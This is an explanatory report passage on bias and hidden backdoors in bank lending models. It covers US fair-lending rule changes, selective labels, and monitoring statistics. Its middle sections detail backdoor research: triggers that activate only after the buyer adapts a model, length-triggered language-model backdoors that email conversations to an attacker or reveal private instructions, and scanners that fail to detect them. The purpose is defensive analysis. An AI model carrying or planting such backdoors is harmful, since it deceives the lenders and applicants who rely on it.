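The courts may not accept the bureau's reading. National Law Review's *CFPB Issues New Fair Lending Rule on Disparate Impact Discrimination* notes that a federal appeals court had recently allowed a disparate-impact suit involving a credit union to proceed. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community development organisations sued to block the changes to Regulation B, though the filing alone does not suspend them. Rouzer reported the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), published by NCLC, one of the two organisations representing the plaintiffs.

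The invented lender's minority applicants would have to prove different things under the two standards. If the bank used the model with the widest gap of the ten for mortgages, they could rely on its effect and point to the nine equally accurate models with smaller gaps. If the bank used the same model for credit cards, a federal claim under the new rule would need evidence that someone intended the gap, and that evidence would mostly be in the vendor's files. The rule's wording also leaves room for dispute about whose intention counts when a prejudiced vendor designs the model and a bank uses it without knowing of the prejudice.

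## Why the failure appears only in use

A bank tests a model on past applications whose outcomes it already knows. Once the model is making real decisions, other people choose its inputs, and the bank may have adapted it to a new task by then. The bank also no longer learns whether the model was right about the people it refuses. A fault can therefore go undetected in testing and still cause harm from the first week of lending.

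### The trigger arrives after the test

A held-out test contains a secret trigger only by accident. The same weakness affects a trial in which staff decide new applications and only record what the model would have done, because Snoogle can wait until the trial ends before it sells anything.

An attacker can also choose a trigger that cannot occur in past data. The code backdoor that Bowen and colleagues tried to plant depended on the year in the prompt. A loan model with a trigger like this would process every past application correctly and start to fail on a date the attacker had picked. The bank could check for this by changing the dates on old applications and running them again, but it would first have to consider that the date might be a trigger.

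### A backdoor that waits for the buyer's changes

Banks may check a model when they download it, then adapt it. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave image classifiers backdoors that work only after the buyer adapts the model. The buyer uses prompt learning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns a border of coloured pixels to put around each picture, so that a model trained on one set of classes can sort pictures into another. The trigger was a small white square in the corner.

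In ResNet50, one of the three standard models attacked, the trigger square sent 97% to 99% of pictures to the attacker's chosen class after adaptation, depending on the task. Without adaptation, a backdoored model put 0.10% of pictures with the square in that class, the same share as a clean model and about what chance would give with 1,000 classes. A bank that knew the trigger and tried it on the downloaded model would have concluded that the model was clean.

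The backdoored model also looked like the better purchase. On a set of small photographs, the backdoored ResNet50 was 91% accurate after adaptation, compared with 52% for the clean version, because the attacker had trained it on similar pictures. Its accuracy on its original task fell from 76% to 72%. Buyers could have noticed this drop by checking the clean model's published accuracy, but they had no reason to do so if they were interested only in the new task.

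Yang and colleagues ran three published scanners on six backdoored models. Neural Cleanse and ABS, which both try to reconstruct a trigger, flagged none of them. MNTD uses a panel of 50 classifiers trained on clean and backdoored models. At least 98% of the panel flagged each of the two models built on BiT-M-RN50, but no more than 40% flagged any of the other four.

Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes a buyer who scans the model, gets a clean result and then adapts it. But Yang and colleagues ran these scanners on models they had already adapted, in which the square worked. Scanning again after adaptation is sensible, but it would not have been enough in this experiment.

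Methods for removing backdoors did little better. One left the trigger working 99% of the time in ResNet50. Another disabled the trigger in a smaller model but cut accuracy on the buyer's task from 78% to 52%. A third lowered accuracy to 14% without removing the backdoor.

The attacker has to know roughly what the buyer will use the model for. When Yang and colleagues prepared a model with photographs of faces and the buyer used it to sort animals and vehicles, the trigger still worked 79% of the time, but the model classified only 11.5% of ordinary pictures correctly, so any buyer would have rejected it. The attack also requires the buyer to follow the vendor's advice on matching old classes to new ones. A vendor who sells to lenders would usually know the task and give that advice, though the study did not test a credit model. The closest use in lending would be a model that reads scanned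 payslips.

### A trigger that ordinary use can reach

Test inputs can also differ from real ones in length. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained language models to misbehave when the input passed a certain length. No particular word triggers the backdoor, so a filter that looks for suspicious text would not detect it.

In one experiment, a simulated user held normal conversations with a model whose planted behaviour was to issue a command to email the conversation to the attacker. The model issued the command with the right contents in 1% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens, 37% of those between 500 and 700, and 75% of those longer than 700. The longest group had only 32 conversations, so its true rate could be from about 58% to 87%. Whether an email would be sent depends on whether the surrounding software carries out such commands without asking anyone.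 Wen and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and did not test any deployed commercial system.

Five hundred tokens is only about a page of text. A bank that tested a loan assistant with single questions might never reach that length, but a customer who asked about three different mortgages would. That customer would set off the trigger and become its victim without needing to know it existed.

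A length trigger could also produce refusals, although Wen and colleagues did not try this on loans. The backdoor would then act as a standing bias against applicants who had more to explain, such as self-employed people with several sources of income.

Adapting the model may not remove the fault. Wen and colleagues planted a length-triggered backdoor that made a model reveal its developer's private instructions, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, against 91.68% for a model that never had the backdoor, so an accuracy test after fine-tuning would have shown almost no sign of it.

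Three existing defences failed or worked only in some conditions. ONION deletes words that look out of place, but even at its strictest setting the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. BAIT, one of the scanners Microsoft used for comparison, did not identify the backdoor. STRIP adds unrelated text to each input and checks whether the model's answers stop varying. It caught the backdoor only if the input was long enough for the added text to push it past the trigger length.

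A tester who suspects that input length is the trigger can find this backdoor easily. Wen and colleagues recommend giving the model the same content at different lengths and looking for a sudden change in its output. With the trigger set at 64 tokens, their model revealed its instructions 15% of the time at 60 tokens and every time at 67, so a handful of lengths would have been enough. A lender could add this to a matched-pair audit by submitting each pair in a short and a long version.

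### Refused applicants leave no outcome

A lender learns whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. This is called the selective labels problem, a name that *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces to work by Lakkaraju and colleagues on bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would commit another crime before trial only if the judge releases him.

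The missing outcomes can far outnumber the known ones. *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 390,644 applications from 2012 in the public files of LendingClub, a US online lender. LendingClub made 53,367 of these loans, and 8,644 of them ended in default. It rejected the other 337,277 applications, or 86% of the total, so nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid.

Suppose the invented lender approves half of its million applications a year and 5% of those loans default. It then sees 25,000 wrongful approvals. But a model with 90% accuracy makes 100,000 errors a year, so the other 75,000 must be refusals of people who would have repaid, and those errors never appear in the lender's records.

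The biased model wrongly refuses another 3,000 minority applicants, and none of these refusals will ever count as an error, because in the records they look the same as refusals that prevented a default. A backdoor that refuses creditworthy people is hidden in the same way, since its refusals produce no bad loans.

If a model applies a stricter standard to a group, the members it approves should default less often than other borrowers, which is one indirect sign of bias. But a group may also default less often because more of its members were far above the cut-off, so a low default rate doesn't prove bias.

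Retraining on the model's own loans can make the bias last. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), which studies models that change the population they are used on, calls learning only from accepted people the naive solution. If the invented lender's model refuses nearly everyone in one district, next year's training data will contain almost no loans from there, and so little evidence that the old model was wrong. Some people in the district may also stop applying.

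The test before purchase may have the same gap, since its outcomes usually come from people whom an earlier model or loan officer approved. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites research finding that testing credit models on approved applicants systematically misrepresents how accurate and fair the models are for everyone who applies.

Lenders have a partial remedy called reject inference. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) explains that they fill in the missing outcomes by reweighting the approved applicants or extrapolating from them. This requires approved applicants who resemble the refused ones, and there are very few of these when a model refuses a whole district. The records of approved and refused applicants may also not be comparable. *Hidden Tails* notes that the loan amount LendingClub recorded for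 an approved borrower could reflect a cut by its credit department, while the amount recorded for a refused applicant was the amount requested.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses disagreement between decision-makers to learn how refused applicants would have repaid. One loan officer might refuse an applicant whom another would approve, so the more lenient officer's loans show how such applicants repay. A bank that replaces all its officers with one model loses this source of information.

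The most direct remedy is to approve a random sample of the people the model refused and see who repays. On the invented figures, about 85% of them would default, so the bank could lose up to $3.4 million on 200 loans of $20,000 each. Smaller loans would reduce the loss, but someone who can repay $1,000 cannot necessarily repay $20,000.

### What the defaults show

Evidence of wrongful approvals arrives late because a borrower may make several payments before stopping. *Hidden Tails* had to leave out loans that had not yet ended in repayment or default. If Snoogle arranges 25 triggered approvals a month and the loans take nine months on average to default, the bank will have made about 225 of these loans by the time a typical early one defaults.

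Even after the defaults arrive, they may be hard to see in the total. A clean test on 10,000 applications still allows the invented lender up to 300 failures a year. Suppose it does make 300 triggered loans among its 500,000, and 60% of them default. That is 180 defaults, where 300 ordinary loans would have produced 15, so the backdoor adds 165. But the yearly total varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

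√(500,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 154.

The excess is therefore only about 1.1 standard deviations. If the lender set an alarm that would go off in 5% of years for a model without the backdoor, the alarm would catch this backdoor in about 28% of years.

Detecting the backdoor is harder in real conditions, because the calculation assumes that the normal default rate is exactly 5% and that borrowers default independently. If a slightly weaker economy raised the rate to 5.1%, it would add 500 defaults, three times as many as the backdoor adds.

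The same 165 defaults become obvious if the bank looks at the right group of loans. Each group in the table contains all 300 triggered loans.

| Loans the bank examines | Defaults expected | Defaults observed | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500,000 | 25,000 | 25,165 | 1.1 |
| One region's 50,000 | 2,500 | 2,665 | 3.4 |
| One broker's 5,000 | 250 | 415 | 10.7 |
| The 300 triggered loans | 15 | 180 | 43.7 |

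A bank that checks 1,000 brokers should expect about one honest broker to exceed three standard deviations by chance, but none to reach 10.7. If Snoogle's customers all came through the same broker, the bank would find them once the loans had gone bad, but if they applied separately from across the country, no broker or region would stand out.

A greedy attacker is easier to notice. If 5,000 people bought the profile-cleaning service and 60% defaulted, the bank would have 2,750 more defaults than expected, or nearly 18 standard deviations. The overall default rate would rise from 5% to 5.55%. The bank would see the rise but might blame the economy, unless it noticed that other lenders had no similar increase.

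### What a bank can check without waiting

The lender can see approval rates immediately. The invented lender receives about 385 minority applications a week. If it normally approves half of them, the standard error of the weekly rate is about 2.5 points. The biased model refuses an extra 15% of these applicants, so the approval rate would drop by six standard errors in the first week. Comparing the weeks before and after the switch also removes most of the effect of long-standing differences in income or debt. A one-point gap would take months to establish, and a bias already present in the old model would cause no drop.

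Monitoring has one advantage over the original test, because anyone who uses a trigger has to send it to the bank, which then has a copy. The bank can compare refused forms with later approved ones and look for unusual loan amounts among early defaults. Snoogle could defeat the comparison by altering each form before the customer first applied.

A better check is to run real applications through the model a second time with a trivial change, such as a loan amount one dollar higher. The decision on an application without a trigger should change only if it was borderline. A trigger in the last digits of the amount would stop working, and so would a signature over the whole form, so triggered applications would change from clear approvals to clear refusals. The check requires a model that returns scores as well as decisions, and an attacker can design a trigger that still works after small changes.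 But the bank does not have to guess the trigger or wait for a default, and the check also works on triggered refusals.

Matched-pair audits can also use real applications, which, unlike invented ones, include any trigger already submitted to the lender. Suppose the lender reruns a year's million applications with the names changed, and 2% of the pairs get different decisions for ordinary reasons, split evenly in both directions. If a trigger adds 300 refusals to one side, the imbalance is only about two standard deviations. If all 300 came from one suspicious broker who submitted 10,000 applications, the imbalance among that broker's applications would be about 21 standard deviations.

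Repeating these audits after every update would catch a standing bias that a new version introduced. It would not catch a bias that depends on facts other than the names, or a backdoor that nobody had used yet. The bank can act only on decisions it can still reproduce, so it has to keep old versions of the model along with the applications.

### How two lending cases came to light

In July 2025, the US student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations about its lending, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The settlement, the Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, sets out the allegations, which Earnest denies.

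Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans scored applicants partly on the average default rate of people who had attended their college. The Attorney General alleges that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically refused anyone who did not have at least a green card, before considering whether they could repay.

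Finding these rules did not require a scanner, because employees had chosen the scorecard's variables and weights by hand, and the college variable was visible in the list of inputs. An accuracy test would not have revealed a problem, because a college's default rate may well help predict defaults. The Attorney General says that Earnest never tested its models for unequal effects. Earnest also designed a later model at least partly to copy decisions from the refinancing product. A test against those decisions would have given the later model a higher score for repeating any unfairness in them.

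Applicants could not easily discover the cause themselves. Staff picked the reasons for a refusal from a menu that sometimes omitted some of the educational variables, so they selected other reasons instead. The evidence came from the Attorney General's investigation of Earnest's policies and practices, which also found internal messages about the biases of individual loan staff. The settlement came almost eight years after Earnest dropped the college variable.

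Earnest must now test its models for fair lending every year and define events that call for another test, such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must record each model's training data, settings and dates of use. It must also keep the inputs, the model's prediction and the decision for each application, and the repayment history for each loan. An investigator could use these records to look for most of the patterns that monitoring can reveal.

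Federal examiners are now less likely to look for a case like this one. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau told Congress in spring 2026 that it had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was instead looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

The Apple Card inquiry began with customer complaints. In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple then described a similar difference. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the department examined thousands of pages of records, interviewed people who had complained and ran a regression analysis on nearly 400,000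 applications from New York.

The department found no evidence of deliberate discrimination or unlawful unequal effects. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. Goldman Sachs could explain its decision for every person who had complained to the department, using factors such as income, debts and missed payments. Couples who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for example because only one spouse's name was on the mortgage. The department did criticise the bank for explaining its decisions poorly and for making customers wait six months to appeal a credit limit.

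The complaints were a good reason to investigate but poor evidence of bias, since either a fair or an unfair model could have produced such results for a few couples. Comparing people with equivalent credit characteristics does not show whether those characteristics are fair measures, and the department treats bias in credit scoring as a separate problem. An analysis of 400,000 applications could also easily miss a trigger that affected a few dozen.

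Neither case involved a backdoor. No regulator, court or researcher appears to have publicly confirmed a deliberate backdoor in a credit model in use, and Help Net Security reports that security researchers have no record of the *BadBone* attack in deployed systems. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the invented lender would miss 300 triggered approvals in most years and a bank that found a backdoor might not announce it. Still, deliberate backdoors in lending are probably much rarer than unintended biases, because a dishonest borrower has simpler methods, such as forging a payslip, and a vendor caught planting a backdoor could lose its whole business.

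### When EU duties begin

Under the EU's AI Act, systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores are high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. The duties for such systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027.

The duties include keeping logs, providing for human oversight and monitoring how a system performs after it is sold. The European Commission must publish guidance on the monitoring plan, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The amendment gives companies more freedom to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, according to the Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Without data on applicants' ethnic origin, a bank cannot compare approval rates by ethnic group.

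Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Act has a grace period for systems already on the market. In general, the duties apply to those systems only if their design changes significantly after the starting date. A loan model that a bank installs before December 2027 may therefore remain exempt as long as its design does not change significantly.
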